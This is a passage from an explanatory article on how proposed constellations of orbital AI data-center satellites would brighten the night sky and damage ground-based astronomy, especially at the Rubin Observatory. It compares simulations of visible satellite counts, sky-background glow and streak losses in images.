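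The companies haven't settled how closely the orbits within a ring would line up, so the astronomers modeled each system in two versions. In the tight version, all orbits cross the equator at exactly 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., except for Cowboy Space's, which cross 48 minutes later. In the relaxed version, each orbit is shifted at random by up to 10 degrees (40 minutes of solar time) in either direction.

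That shift hardly changes how many satellites are in view, but it changes the pattern they form. Satellites in the tight orbits form distinct bright arcs, while those in the relaxed orbits fill the gap between the two rings and spread over nearly the whole sky, because a 40-minute shift is as large as the distance between the rings at latitude 30. In SpaceX's case, the shell also covers part of the sky, and Boley and colleagues compare the combined shape to a pair of overalls.

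For each date, hour and latitude, the simulation finds the satellites that are outside Earth's shadow and above the observer's horizon, then assigns each a magnitude with the matt-sphere formula. Team members independently wrote two programs to do this. One builds on the code from their 2021 study and follows the satellites along their orbits with Rebound, a program for calculating the motion of bodies in space. The other is a separate Python program. The two gave consistent results, which makes a programming error unlikely. But both use the same orbits and brightness formula, so their agreement is not evidence that those are right.

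The table gives the counts for the tight versions at latitude 30 in midwinter. The star counts come from a star catalog, are for a randomly chosen moment, and include the same allowance for atmospheric dimming.

| Brighter than | SpaceX, 6 p.m. | Blue Origin, 6 p.m. | Cowboy Space, 7 p.m. | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magnitude 0 | 5,100 | 280 | 320 | about 1 |
| magnitude 3 | 66,000 | 4,400 | 1,300 | 56 |
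| magnitude 4 | 85,000 | 6,100 | 1,500 | 180 |
| magnitude 5 | 98,000 | 7,100 | 1,700 | 500 |
| magnitude 5, more than 10° above the horizon | 79,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 470 |
| magnitude 6 | 110,000 | 7,700 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| magnitude 7 | 110,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 4,000 |

In the relaxed versions, 75,000 SpaceX satellites, 5,700 from Blue Origin and 1,500 from Cowboy Space are more than 10 degrees above the horizon and brighter than magnitude 5.

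The totals agree with the geometry of a ring. Blue Origin's 8,000 satellites are 16 percent of its constellation, close to the sixth expected when a ring at 1,000 km is overhead. For SpaceX, an eighth to a sixth of the ring satellites, depending on altitude, would be 75,000 to 100,000. The rings therefore supply most of the SpaceX satellites in the table, and the shell supplies the rest.

At 6 p.m. in midwinter at latitude 30, the Sun is about 11.5 degrees below the horizon. Many stars are out, but the remaining twilight hides the faintest ones and would hide faint satellites too. Cowboy Space's satellites are far fewer, but their delayed orbit brings them to their highest point at 7 p.m., which is worse for stargazers because the Sun is 24 degrees down and the sky is fully dark.

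### Season and latitude

A ring keeps to the same solar hours all year, so the season determines whether it is overhead in daylight or darkness. At latitude 30, the last satellites of a ring at 1,000 km set between about 8 and 9 p.m. In midwinter, full night begins at about 6:30 p.m., so parts of the rings cross a dark sky for around two hours. In midsummer, full night begins at about 8:40 p.m., when the rings have set or are about to. The same happens in reverse before dawn.

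In the tropics, the length of the day changes little and the Sun sinks steeply. The rings are highest at dusk, and at the equator those at 1,000 km set within an hour of the start of full night in every season. SpaceX's shell adds sunlit satellites across the whole tropical sky, but they soon enter Earth's shadow, as today's constellations do.

Near latitude 50, winter evenings are dark well before 6 p.m. Observers would see parts of the rings rise and move across the sky as soon as darkness falls. They would see little of the shell, which at that latitude reaches only about 10 degrees above the horizon.

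Closer to the poles, the rings don't set. If a ring passed exactly over the pole at 1,000 km, people above 60 degrees latitude could see part of it at midnight. The real rings miss the pole by several degrees, so one is visible at midnight from somewhat farther south and the other only from farther north. Boley and colleagues likewise find that part of the rings would be visible throughout the long winter night at latitudes above about 60 degrees.

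One example is Inuvik, a town at 68° N in Canada's Northwest Territories, where the Sun doesn't rise at the December solstice. A ring of satellites would be in the sky there all 24 hours, and its width and brightness would change as Earth turned. Around the equinoxes, it would be visible all night. Research stations in Antarctica would have the same conditions at the June solstice. For SpaceX's system, the simulation shows tens of thousands of satellites brighter than magnitude 5 over the polar regions, even at midnight.

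Jangid and colleagues separately simulated the SpaceX constellation as seen from the Rubin Observatory, at 30° S, and also found that the brightest passes cluster around twilight. When the Sun is 21 degrees below the horizon, only satellites in a limited part of the sky are still lit, and that part moves with the seasons. As the Sun sinks farther, satellites in the shell go dark before those in the rings, so the rings make up a growing share of the satellites still lit.

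But the two studies disagree about the season. Jangid and colleagues report that the fewest ring satellites are visible in July, the southern winter, while Boley and colleagues expect the rings to be most intrusive then. The geometry suggests that the rings would be easier to see in winter. At latitude 30, the Sun is 21 degrees below the horizon at about 6:45 p.m. in midwinter, when the rings are still well up in the west, and at about 9 p.m. in midsummer, when nearly all of them have set. The studies may disagree because their modeled rings cross the equator at different hours, since a shift of an hour or two would be enough to change the result.

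At midnight, for most of the world's population, the ring satellites are in sunlight but below the horizon, and nearly all of the shell is in Earth's shadow. John Barentine's February warning to Sky & Telescope that people in most places would see the satellites from dusk to dawn therefore also needs some qualification. His statement in Pultarova's *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy* (2026) that they would be fully sunlit "even as seen from the ground at midnight" is true near the poles.

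Barentine's statements fit SpaceX's original application better than its current plan. The application, filed in January, allowed altitudes up to 2,000 km, where some satellites would stay lit and in view until the Sun was 81 degrees below the horizon, which covers most of the night almost anywhere. In its May letter, SpaceX lowered the maximum altitude to 1,002 km, which would give people at low and middle latitudes several hours around midnight with few or no visible data centers.

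Boley, Lawler and Rein published an earlier simulation in March, based on the January filing. CleanTechnica's *A Million New SpaceX Satellites Will Destroy the Night Sky* (2026), a reprint of their article, shows the sky at 50° N at midnight on the summer solstice, with tens of thousands of satellites bright enough to see. That moment is unusually favorable for seeing satellites because the Sun is only 16.6 degrees below the horizon. At 30° N at the same hour, the Sun would be 36.6 degrees below the horizon, far enough to put every SpaceX satellite overhead in Earth's shadow.

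### Would satellites outnumber stars by 100 to one?

The counts support a ratio of that size, but only for the full SpaceX constellation and around dusk or dawn.

The ratio of satellites to stars also depends on how dark the sky is. At magnitude 5, roughly the limit under moderate light pollution, SpaceX's 98,000 satellites outnumber the 500 visible stars by almost 200 to one. The ratio falls to about 65 at magnitude 6 and below 30 at magnitude 7, because the number of stars rises steeply toward fainter magnitudes, while nearly all the simulated satellites are brighter than magnitude 5. The ratio would therefore be worst in cities, with more than 1,000 satellites for each star at magnitude 3.

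At magnitude 5, there would be about 14 Blue Origin satellites for every star, and between 3 and 4 Cowboy Space satellites. Under a very dark sky, Cowboy Space's satellites would no longer outnumber the stars.

The model includes 1,198,120 SpaceX satellites, but the application is for one million. Scaling the count down to match the application leaves about 82,000 brighter than magnitude 5, which is still more than 160 times the number of stars, so the model's extra satellites are not the main reason the headline figure is so high.

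Brightness affects the count far more. If every satellite were five magnitudes fainter than the sphere, like the typical one in Jangid and colleagues' model, only those now listed as brighter than magnitude 0 would be brighter than magnitude 5. SpaceX would have 5,100 of these in the tight version and 3,900 in the relaxed one, still eight to ten times the number of stars. Blue Origin would have 280 and Cowboy Space 320, each fewer than the number of stars.

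This conversion is rough because a real satellite's brightness, unlike a sphere's, depends on which way its panels face. Satellites overhead at dusk could be fainter than calculated, and others could be much brighter. No sphere in the model is brighter than about magnitude −2, so dimming the satellites by seven magnitudes, about what the IAU's limit requires at 1,000 km, would leave none brighter than about magnitude 5.

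Frommer presents two renderings by Shane Ross that show such a change, from brilliant rings to faint points. The Sun is 13 to 17 degrees below the horizon at the place and hour they depict, depending on the season, so the sky is somewhat darker than at 6 p.m. in the table.

The March simulation by Boley, Lawler and Rein also started from the observed brightness of Starlinks, but it showed tens of thousands of visible satellites. The astronomers scaled that brightness up for the growth from one Starlink generation to the next and for the greater power a data center needs. The larger area alone would brighten a satellite by 2.2 magnitudes, enough to take it from magnitude 7, just too faint for the unaided eye, to 4.8, which is visible under a moderately light-polluted sky.

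## Would the sky between the satellites get brighter too?

The night sky glows faintly even where no star or satellite is visible, and astronomers call this glow the sky background. In *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026), Olivier Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), attributes about 60 percent of it at a very dark site to airglow, which is light emitted by molecules in the upper atmosphere. Another 30 percent is sunlight reflected by dust between the planets, and about 4 percent is starlight scattered by the air. Hainaut then calculates how much light satellites would add.

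### Diffuse and scattered light

Satellites can brighten the background in two ways. One is diffuse light from satellites that an instrument cannot pick out individually because they are too faint, move too fast or lie too close together. Their light still reaches the detector and slightly brightens their patch of sky, much as stars too faint to see individually form the band of the Milky Way.

How much diffuse light an instrument records from satellites depends on its sensitivity. A camera on a large telescope detects practically every sunlit satellite in low orbit as a streak, so the light is confined to the streaks. A spectrograph, which spreads light out by color, needs a brighter source and often detects no streak, so the satellite's light blends into the background. Diffuse light can therefore matter for spectrographs, as it can for all-sky cameras and the naked eye.

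As a satellite's light passes through the atmosphere, molecules and fine particles scatter some of it, and part of the scattered light enters telescopes that are pointing elsewhere. The full Moon brightens the whole sky in the same way. Scattered light affects every instrument on the ground, and astronomers can't avoid it by masking the satellites' streaks.

### Why a brighter background hides faint objects

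Software can subtract the average background from an image but not its random variation. Suppose a detector collects S photons a second from a faint galaxy and B photons a second from the sky in front of it. After t seconds it has St photons from the galaxy and Bt from the sky, and the sky's contribution varies at random by about √(Bt). The galaxy stands out by the ratio

signal / noise ≈ St / √(Bt) = S √(t / B)

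This ratio stays constant only if the exposure time increases in proportion to the background, so a sky that is 10 percent brighter requires exposures 10 percent longer. If the exposure time is fixed, the minimum detectable brightness increases with the square root of the background. Under a sky 11 times as bright, an object would have to be 3.3 times as bright, or 1.3 magnitudes brighter, to show up equally well.

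At the best observatory sites, artificial light adds less than 1 percent to the natural background. Hainaut regards 10 percent as incompatible with a state-of-the-art observatory.

### Hainaut's simulation of the SpaceX constellation

Hainaut compared all added light with a moonless sky of magnitude 22 per square arcsecond. Each patch of this sky measuring one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) on a side gives as much light as one star of magnitude 22.

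For diffuse light, he multiplied the number of sunlit satellites in a patch of sky by the light of each one. For scattered light, he used a formula that two astronomers developed in 1991 for moonlight:

B = f(ρ) × I × 10^(−0.4kX₀) × [1 − 10^(−0.4kX)]

I is the light that arrives from the satellite at the top of the atmosphere. The next factor accounts for the light lost in the air on the way down, and the factor in square brackets is the fraction of a beam's light that the air along the telescope's line of sight removes. X₀ and X measure the amount of air along these two paths, and k is 0.125 magnitudes. For a telescope pointed straight up, the bracket is about 0.11. The function f(ρ) describes how strongly air scatters light through the angle ρ between the satellite and the direction of view. Fine particles scatter most light close to its original direction, but molecules scatter it widely,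 so the added glow covers the whole sky.

Hainaut tested the model on the full Moon, and it gave the expected sky brightness of about magnitude 18 per square arcsecond. It also reproduced the known contribution of scattered starlight.

He then simulated one million SpaceX satellites over ESO's Paranal Observatory in Chile, at 24.6° S, with the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon. That is more than an hour and a half after sunset, when the sky is fully dark but most satellites are still in sunlight. His maps show the same SpaceX values for the Sun 24 degrees below the horizon, about 15 minutes later. He considered three brightnesses, each defined as the magnitude a satellite would have from 550 km away.

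Each cell in the table gives a value for the sky overhead, then one for 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side. The first row is Hainaut's comparison case, a set of communications constellations that includes Starlink. The last column is calculated from his average number of streaks in a five-minute exposure and assumes that streaks fall at random.

| Constellation | Satellites per square degree | Diffuse light, share of dark sky | Scattered light, share of dark sky | Exposures with at least one streak |
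|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 satellites, magnitude 7 | 0.009; 0.053 | 0.03%; 0.16% | 0.011%; 0.018% | 13%; 55% |
| SpaceX, magnitude 7 | 0.58; 1.6 | 0.6%; 1.5% | 0.11%; 0.15% | 99%; nearly 100% |
| SpaceX, magnitude 6 | 0.58; 1.6 | 1.5%; 3.8% | 0.27%; 0.38% | 99%; nearly 100% |
| SpaceX, magnitude 5 | 0.58; 1.6 | 3.7%; 9.5% | 0.68%; 0.94% | 99%; nearly 100% |

The share of exposures with a streak is the same for all three brightnesses because a large telescope detects even the faintest of these satellites. But the harm a streak does to an observation depends on its brightness, especially at the Rubin Observatory.

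For images from large telescopes, only the scattered light counts as background, and it stays below 1 percent in all three cases. Diffuse light is a more serious problem for spectrographs. It exceeds 1 percent in part of the sky at magnitude 7 and comes close to 10 percent at magnitude 5.

A short calculation comes close to one of Hainaut's diffuse values, a 1.5 percent increase in sky brightness. A square degree contains about 13 million square arcseconds, so that much dark sky gives as much light as a star of magnitude 4.2. A satellite at an altitude of 900 km, seen 30 degrees above the horizon, is about 1,550 km away. If it is magnitude 7 at 550 km, it appears at magnitude 9.2 at that distance and gives about 1 percent of the light of the square degree behind it. With 1.6 such satellites per square degree, the sky brightens by about 1.6 percent.

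For the sky overhead, the same method gives at least 1.3 percent if the satellites are no higher than 1,000 km, the maximum altitude in Hainaut's description. His table lists 0.6 percent, so the overhead values for diffuse light may be too low by a factor of two or more.

Two simplifications matter more. Hainaut corrected each satellite's brightness for distance but not for the angle of sunlight. He says this method reproduces the brightness of real Starlinks to within about a magnitude. He also spread the sun-synchronous satellites over ordinary orbits all around Earth, so his simulated sky has no rings at dusk and dawn.

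### How the added light grows

For a given arrangement of orbits, the added light is proportional to the number of satellites and to the light each one reflects. A satellite of magnitude 5 is 6.3 times as bright as one of magnitude 7, so one million satellites of magnitude 5 brighten the sky as much as 6.3 million of magnitude 7. If SpaceX could not dim its one million satellites from magnitude 5 to 7, it would have to cut their number to about 160,000 to reduce the added light by the same amount.

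The same rule extends Hainaut's result to the brightness estimates for data-center satellites. For satellites as dim per square meter as Starlinks (magnitude 4 to 5 at 550 km), the scattered light would be 0.7 to 2.4 percent of the dark sky's brightness, around or slightly above the limit for a first-class site.

Satellites as bright as the matt sphere of Boley and colleagues would brighten the sky far more. Overhead at 550 km at sunset, the sphere is about 1,200 times as bright as a magnitude 7 satellite. Scattered light alone would then add 130 to 180 percent of the dark sky's brightness, making even the gaps between streaks more than twice as bright as they are now. This estimate is rough, because a sphere low in the sky on the Sun's side shows more of its dark half and would be fainter. Still, the brighter background would be a very serious problem unless SpaceX dims its satellites well,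 in which case it would be minor.

Some of the most alarming numbers in the coverage of Hainaut's study are about orbiting mirrors, not data centers. ESO's press release on the study, *Beyond the limit* (2026), discusses the SpaceX constellation together with 50,000 mirrors that the start-up Reflect Orbital hopes to launch. The statement that the sky could become three to four times brighter refers to the mirrors.

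### A tenfold rise near twilight?

Jangid and colleagues found that SpaceX's data centers could raise the sky background at the Rubin Observatory by more than 1,000 percent near twilight when there is no Moon. A 1,000 percent increase is about 100 times the highest value in Hainaut's table for the same company's satellites. It would make the sky 11 times as bright, a change of 2.6 magnitudes.

The derivation is in an appendix to their paper. At each moment of the night, the researchers took every satellite that was in sunlight and above the telescope's lowest viewing angle, and added up the light. They divided the total by an area of sky and added the result to the natural background:

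μ = −2.5 log₁₀(f + F / Ω)

Here μ is the new sky brightness in magnitudes, f is the natural background from Rubin's sky model, F is the total light of the satellites, and Ω is the area over which the researchers spread that light.

The results cover two nights in 2026. On 15 July, at new Moon, the satellites brighten the background sky by more than 1,000 percent in four of Rubin's six color filters. In the three bluest filters, the background is up to three magnitudes brighter well into the night. On 29 June, at full Moon, the same satellites brighten it by only about 150 percent, because moonlight has already brightened the sky. On both nights the effect peaks in twilight and falls to near zero in the middle of the night.

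The formula has no step for scattering in the air, so it describes diffuse light. Scattering could not produce the 1,000 percent increase. In Hainaut's model, the full Moon adds about 39 times the light of the dark sky overhead, and a 1,000 percent increase is about a quarter of that. For scattered light to brighten the sky that much, about eight million satellites of magnitude 6 would have to be above the horizon at once.

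Diffuse light is the wrong measure of the background in Rubin's images, though. The camera records most of these satellites as streaks, and Jangid and colleagues count the damage from the streaks separately, so they count the same light twice when they also spread it evenly over the sky. Their figure is more relevant to a spectrograph or an all-sky camera than to the dark areas of a Rubin image. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they have not adequately captured scattered light, and they call for a more detailed study.

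The remaining difference comes partly from the satellites' brightness. Jangid and colleagues' typical satellite has a magnitude of 6 as seen from the telescope, while Hainaut's faintest case has a magnitude of about 9.2 at 30 degrees above the horizon. If the satellites were magnitude 6, Hainaut's 1.6 satellites per square degree would add about 31 percent to the brightness of the dark sky instead of 1.5 percent. Glints bring the increase to 60 percent or more. A satellite of magnitude 2 gives 40 times as much light as one of magnitude 6, so the 2.5 percent of crossings brighter than magnitude 2 contribute at least as much light as all the typical ones together.

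The time of day and the orbits account for another part. Jangid and colleagues kept the sun-synchronous satellites in their rings, which are high in the sky at dusk. At the average brightness just described, an increase of 1,000 percent would require about 26 satellites per square degree. In Boley and colleagues' model, the SpaceX constellation averages about 5 per square degree over the whole sky at 6 p.m. in midwinter, but the density inside a ring is much higher.

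An elevenfold brightening is therefore plausible for diffuse light in and near a ring at dusk. As an average over the whole sky, it looks several times too high, since 5 satellites per square degree would add about 200 percent. Jangid and colleagues do not give the value of Ω they used, so it is hard to tell whether their figure is for the area in and near a ring or for the whole sky.

Jangid and colleagues write that their estimates confirm earlier predictions of much worse conditions around twilight. Hainaut's results for data centers don't support an increase of that size, but they don't contradict it either, because the two studies assume different orbits and brightnesses and Hainaut gives background values only for full night. No published study has yet calculated the scattered light from satellites arranged in rings with the brightness Jangid and colleagues expect.

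### Debris and earlier estimates

Both forecasts leave out fragments too small to track, which also reflect sunlight. *The proliferation of space objects* (Kocifaj, Kundracik and colleagues, 2021) estimated that all the satellites and debris then in orbit might already be making the sky overhead about 10 percent brighter than its natural level. Kocifaj and colleagues called this estimate preliminary, and Hainaut also thinks it needs refinement. If it is right, existing objects add far more light than a million satellites of magnitude 7 would.

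In early forecasts, intact satellites added little to the brightness of the sky. *Analytical simulations of the effect of satellite constellations* (2021) estimated that about 60,000 of them would brighten the worst-affected parts of the sky by no more than 1 percent, as long as they weren't ground into microscopic debris. *Visibility Predictions for Near-Future Satellite Megaconstellations* estimated that in midsummer twilight at latitude 50, the satellites planned at the time would give about 4 percent as much light as the stars, not counting any scattering in the air.

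Small fragments matter because breaking an object apart exposes more surface to the Sun. If a collision shattered a solar array of several hundred square meters, the fragments could keep brightening the sky, and the operator would have no control over how they reflect light.

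## What would ground-based optical telescopes lose?

A brighter sky slightly degrades every part of a telescope's image. A satellite crossing the field of view does much more damage, but mostly along its own path. How much astronomers lose therefore depends on how many satellites cross each image, how bright they are and what the astronomers are looking for.

### What a streak does to a digital image

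Astronomical cameras record light on silicon chips called charge-coupled devices (CCDs). Each pixel turns light into electrons and stores them until the exposure ends and the electronics count them. The telescope follows the stars during the exposure, so a star's light stays on the same few pixels, while a satellite's light crosses thousands. In its statement on satellites, the Rubin Observatory estimates that a satellite in low orbit moves about 15 degrees during one of its telescope's 30-second exposures. The field of view is 3.5 degrees wide, so the streak runs from one edge to the other.

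Along the streak, the satellite's light swamps whatever lies behind it. Software looks for the streak and masks it, marking those pixels as unusable, and no later processing can recover what they would have shown. The mask also has to cover the streak's wings, the faint light on either side. These extend over arcminutes (an arcminute is 1/60 of a degree) and are hard to model or remove, according to *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (Kandula, Kelvin and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop on Rubin and satellites.

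Brighter satellites also leave ghost trails, one reason for the IAU's brightness limit. The Rubin camera reads each chip through 16 channels at once, and a strong signal in one channel leaks slightly into others. This crosstalk adds parallel copies of the satellite's streak on the same chip and on neighboring chips. Astronomers can subtract the ghosts if they know exactly how much signal leaks, but the leak is not proportional to the signal. According to Kandula and colleagues, calibrating it takes millions of star images and works only for satellites fainter than about magnitude 6.5 to 7.

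At higher brightness, the pixels fill up. A pixel in the Rubin camera holds about 130,000 electrons, and any excess spills into its neighbors. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) reports that around bright stars, the spilled charge forms bleed trails that fan out into a trumpet shape near the edge of the chip. On chips from one manufacturer, dark columns also run across the whole chip.

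The brightest satellites can ruin the data from entire camera chips. Jangid and colleagues reproduce a real Rubin Observatory image from April 2026 with two parallel streaks. The brighter streak made the data from several chips scientifically useless, and some of that data failed the first steps of image processing. Many other chips had severe errors in the sky background.

Very faint streaks cause a different problem because the software may not recognize them as streaks. In one example from the workshop report, a streak 1.8 times as strong as the noise appeared in the catalog as a group of separate objects. When the streak was about as strong as the noise, only one or two false objects appeared, with nothing to show that they were part of a line. Glints can also be mistaken for real objects. A half-second flash of magnitude 16 delivers as much light as a magnitude 20.5 star in 30 seconds,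 and Rubin would easily detect such a star.

### Why the Rubin Observatory is so exposed

Rubin's field of view is seven times as wide as the full Moon, so many satellites cross it, and its 8.4-meter mirror collects enough light to record even the faint ones. In a talk to the US National Academies, *Interference with optical astronomy by new bright satellites*, Tyson (2026) said many satellites are 100 million times as bright as the faintest objects Rubin seeks. This 20-magnitude difference is more than the camera and its software can handle in one image.

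Hainaut compared Rubin with FORS2, a more traditional camera with a field only a tenth of a degree wide, on one of the 8.2-meter telescopes at Paranal. The table gives his results for one million SpaceX satellites with the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon. The first value in each pair is for the sky overhead, and the second is for 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side.

| Camera and exposure | Satellite's magnitude at 550 km | Streaks per exposure | Share of field lost |
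|---|---|---|---|
| FORS2, 300 seconds | 7 | 4; 12 | 6%; 16% |
| Rubin, 15 seconds | 7 | 12; 31 | 1%; 3% |
| Rubin, 15 seconds | 6 | 12; 31 | 39%; 162% |
| Rubin, 15 seconds | 5 | 12; 31 | 1,160%; 1,950% |

Values above 100 percent mean that, on average, more than one streak damages each pixel. Hainaut expects Rubin's switch to 30-second exposures to double the counts.

At magnitude 7, FORS2, the narrow camera, loses a larger share of its field than Rubin does. Hainaut treats each streak as 5 arcseconds wide, which is 1.4 percent of the width of a FORS2 image but a tiny fraction of the width of a Rubin image. Rubin's losses jump once satellites are bright enough to cause ghost trails, because each satellite then damages many strips of the image instead of one.

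FORS2 would lose more than 1 percent of its field for most of the night, except when the Sun is more than 60 degrees below the horizon. That happens for about two hours a night in spring and autumn, four in winter and not at all in summer. Hainaut's model spreads the ring satellites evenly around Earth, so it probably overstates the losses around midnight and understates them at dusk.

### Simulating a year of observations

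Jangid and colleagues made a much more detailed calculation for Rubin alone. They took a year of exposures (108,011 over 300 nights) from the simulated schedule the observatory uses for planning and worked out which satellites would cross each one.

Their constellation has 998,240 satellites in 94 shells, about half in SpaceX's inclined orbits and half in its sun-synchronous ones. In each group, about half of the satellites orbit near 700 km and the rest near 1,000 km. The researchers spaced the satellites evenly along their orbits, since nobody can predict where each one will be. The calculation has six stages:

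1. **Screening.** The researchers followed one satellite from each orbital plane through the day and kept only the exposures that pointed within 5 degrees of its path. This took 11 minutes on 40 processor cores and spared them from tracking a million satellites through every exposure.
2. **Crossings.** For the remaining exposures, they calculated the position of every satellite in the relevant shells at ten moments, about 3 seconds apart. A satellite counted as a crossing if it came within 1.75 degrees of the center of the field. They also checked whether it was in sunlight. This stage took 14 hours.
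3. **Viewing direction.** They converted the positions into height above the horizon and compass direction at Rubin, and did the same for the Sun.
4. **Brightness.** They calculated the magnitude of each sunlit satellite with their model of an enlarged Starlink.
5. **Streak brightness.** They worked out how many electrons the satellite would leave in each pixel along its path.
6. **Pixel loss.** They masked the affected pixels and added up the area lost in each exposure.

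The second stage slightly undercounts crossings because a satellite that crosses only the edge of the field can enter and leave between two of the ten moments.

The fifth stage matters because a satellite of a given magnitude does less harm if its light is spread over more pixels. A telescope focused on the stars records a satellite slightly out of focus, because the satellite is so much closer. Jangid and colleagues calculate the width of the blur, in arcseconds, as

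θ = √[θ₀² + (206,265 D / s)²]

Here θ₀ is the blur of a star's image (0.67 arcseconds), D is the mirror's diameter, s is the distance to the satellite, and 206,265 converts radians to arcseconds. The focus term is 1.7 arcseconds for a satellite 1,000 km away and 2.5 arcseconds for one 700 km away.

By these formulas, a satellite of magnitude 6 produces roughly 5,000 electrons in each pixel of its streak in the blue-green filter. That is about 4 percent of what a pixel can hold, so the typical satellite in this model does not saturate the camera. A satellite would have to be near magnitude 3 to saturate it. But 5,000 electrons is still a very large signal for Rubin because, according to the workshop report, most of its science depends on light that produces only a few electrons per pixel.

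In the final stage, the researchers masked a strip 100 pixels (20 arcseconds) wide along each ordinary streak and 500 pixels wide along each saturated one. If a satellite was brighter than magnitude 2, they counted every chip it crossed as lost. Where streaks overlapped, they counted the shared pixels once and checked whether the combined light would saturate pixels that neither streak could saturate alone.

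The camera has 189 chips of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, and a streak through the middle of the field is about 63,000 pixels long. An ordinary streak spoils about 0.2 percent of the camera's pixels, and a saturated one about 1 percent. A satellite brighter than magnitude 2 would spoil all of the roughly 15 chips it crosses, or 8 percent of the pixels.

These percentages are why astronomers can tolerate today's satellites. Meredith Rawls, one of the researchers, told Space.com in *Satellite streaks* that streaks will appear in a large fraction of Rubin's exposures but affect very few pixels. A million data centers would change that by putting many streaks in the same exposure.

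### How much Rubin would lose

| Result for the full constellation | Value |
|---|---|
| Satellites crossing the field per night, sunlit or dark | about 180,000 |
| Sunlit streaks per night | about 60,000 |
| Exposures with a sunlit streak, worst nights | more than 80% |
| Exposures with a sunlit streak, yearly average | about 20% |
| Exposures that lose no pixels | 82.2% |
| Exposures with at least one saturated streak | 6.4% |
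| Exposures with a satellite brighter than magnitude 2 | 0.7% |
| Pixels lost near twilight, typical night | 5–10% |
| Pixels lost in the worst single exposure | 96% |

The yearly average is far below the peak because sunlit satellites appear mostly near twilight. Jangid and colleagues define twilight broadly, as any time the Sun is less than 25 degrees below the horizon, and a quarter of Rubin's exposures fall within it. The median twilight exposure contains about 100 streaks, but the mean is 295 because some contain thousands. The roughly 27,000 twilight exposures contain about 8 million streaks in total, nearly nine-tenths of the 9 million bright streaks in the simulated year. Most of the other exposures have none because the satellites that cross them are in Earth's shadow.

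In summer, a larger share of Rubin's exposures falls in the hours when many satellites are still lit. At its latitude, the Sun is more than 30 degrees below the horizon for less than four hours on a midsummer night, compared with about nine on a midwinter night. Pixel losses, however, peak near the end of the southern winter, around August and September, when the average twilight exposure briefly loses more than 30 percent of its pixels.

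The share of affected exposures is a poor measure of the harm, because it barely rises once every twilight image has a streak. The Rubin Observatory cites an earlier simulation in which 40,000 satellites left a trail in about 10 percent of all images and in most of those taken in twilight. Jangid and colleagues simulated one million satellites, 25 times as many, but the share of all images affected only doubled, to about 20 percent, because the additional satellites mostly added streaks to images that already had some.

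Averaged over the year, the loss of pixels is modest. If a quarter of the exposures lose 7 percent and the rest lose almost nothing, Rubin loses slightly less than 2 percent of its pixels. Hainaut puts weather losses at Paranal at about 10 percent of observing time and equipment failures at less than 3 percent. Although Jangid and colleagues acknowledge that bad weather and other causes will spoil more observations than satellites will, the satellite losses, unlike those from weather, are concentrated in twilight.

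The study's nightly and yearly streak counts are inconsistent. About 60,000 sunlit streaks a night over 300 nights would make 18 million, twice the yearly total. The yearly total includes only streaks of magnitude 12.5 or brighter, but half the streaks are unlikely to be fainter than that when the typical satellite is magnitude 6. The nightly figure may therefore be too high by up to a factor of two.

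### What the pixel count leaves out

The largest uncertainty is how much damage a magnitude 6 satellite does beyond its streak. Jangid and colleagues mask only the streak unless the satellite is brighter than magnitude 2. Hainaut also counts the ghost trails, and his rule would apply to most of their satellites. A satellite that appears at magnitude 6 from 1,200 km away would be magnitude 4.3 at 550 km, which is brighter than the brightest case in his table. Under his rule, Rubin would lose nearly everything it recorded in twilight, instead of 5 to 10 percent.

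The observatory's position falls between the two. The observatory says that satellites fainter than magnitude 6 to 7 typically leave the rest of the image usable, while brighter ones can affect an entire chip. The typical satellite in the simulation is right at that boundary, so the actual loss depends on how well Rubin's software can remove ghost trails somewhat too bright for the standard correction. If it can't remove them, the study's estimates of pixel loss are much too low.

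The satellites' size, by contrast, could reduce saturation and weaken the ghosts by spreading the light over more pixels. Jangid and colleagues' formula for the blur includes the mirror's diameter but not the satellite's, while the workshop report includes both. A satellite 70 meters long spans 14 arcseconds at a distance of 1,000 km. If its long side lies across its direction of travel, its light covers a strip about eight times as wide as the study assumes, with an eighth as many electrons in each pixel. However, a mask 20 arcseconds wide would barely cover the streak.

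Jangid and colleagues name several limitations themselves:

- Their test for saturation uses the sharp profile of a star, so it probably classifies too many streaks as saturated.
- The pixel count ignores streaks too faint to detect, which can still distort measurements of nearby objects.
- The simulation leaves out debris, and it ignores dark satellites that briefly block the light of a star or galaxy.
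- The researchers know where every simulated satellite is, while real astronomers often have inaccurate orbits and must work out whether a flash came from a satellite.

The simulation also leaves out satellites that are climbing to their final orbits or descending from them. Tyson, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, who works on Rubin, expects these satellites to be a serious problem because new ones would pause in a low orbit before climbing. With constant launches, the waiting satellites would form permanent bright lanes that Rubin could not avoid. In his slides, he compares the glare to that of a half Moon but gives no calculation.

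The slides also state that a single 270-kilowatt satellite would look as bright as the full Moon. It could look that bright only to an observer in the beam of sunlight reflected, as by a mirror, from an almost perfectly flat array, and only for about a second. In the brightest model of its ordinary appearance, a matt sphere, the satellite is about 12 magnitudes fainter than the full Moon.

### A check against real satellites

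*The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (Mallama, Karpov and Cole, 2026) starts from 32 million brightness measurements instead of simulated orbits. MMT9, a robotic observatory in Russia, made these measurements of 11,241 satellites, rocket bodies and pieces of debris during 2025. Each of its nine cameras covers 99 square degrees of sky and takes ten images a second.

The researchers first calculated that the sky contains an average of 0.00076 objects brighter than magnitude 7 per square degree, or one in every 1,300 square degrees. The cameras observed for a combined 22.3 million seconds, and their images covered 22.1 billion square degrees, counting the same sky again each time. The researchers divided the number of measurements brighter than magnitude 7, about 16.8 million, by that area. The count includes a correction for Russian objects missing from the public data,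 which adds 4 percent for satellites launched since 2020 and 80 percent for older rockets.

An exposure also catches objects that enter the field after it begins. To account for these, Mallama and colleagues divided the surrounding sky into cells and ran 1,000 trials for each cell to see how often an object would enter the field. In each trial, the object started at a random place and moved in a random direction at 0.88 degrees a second, the speed of a satellite overhead at 500 km. The chance of catching an object brighter than magnitude 7 is 4.0 percent for a field 5 degrees on a side and a 5-second exposure, and 15 percent for a field 10 degrees on a side and a 10-second exposure.

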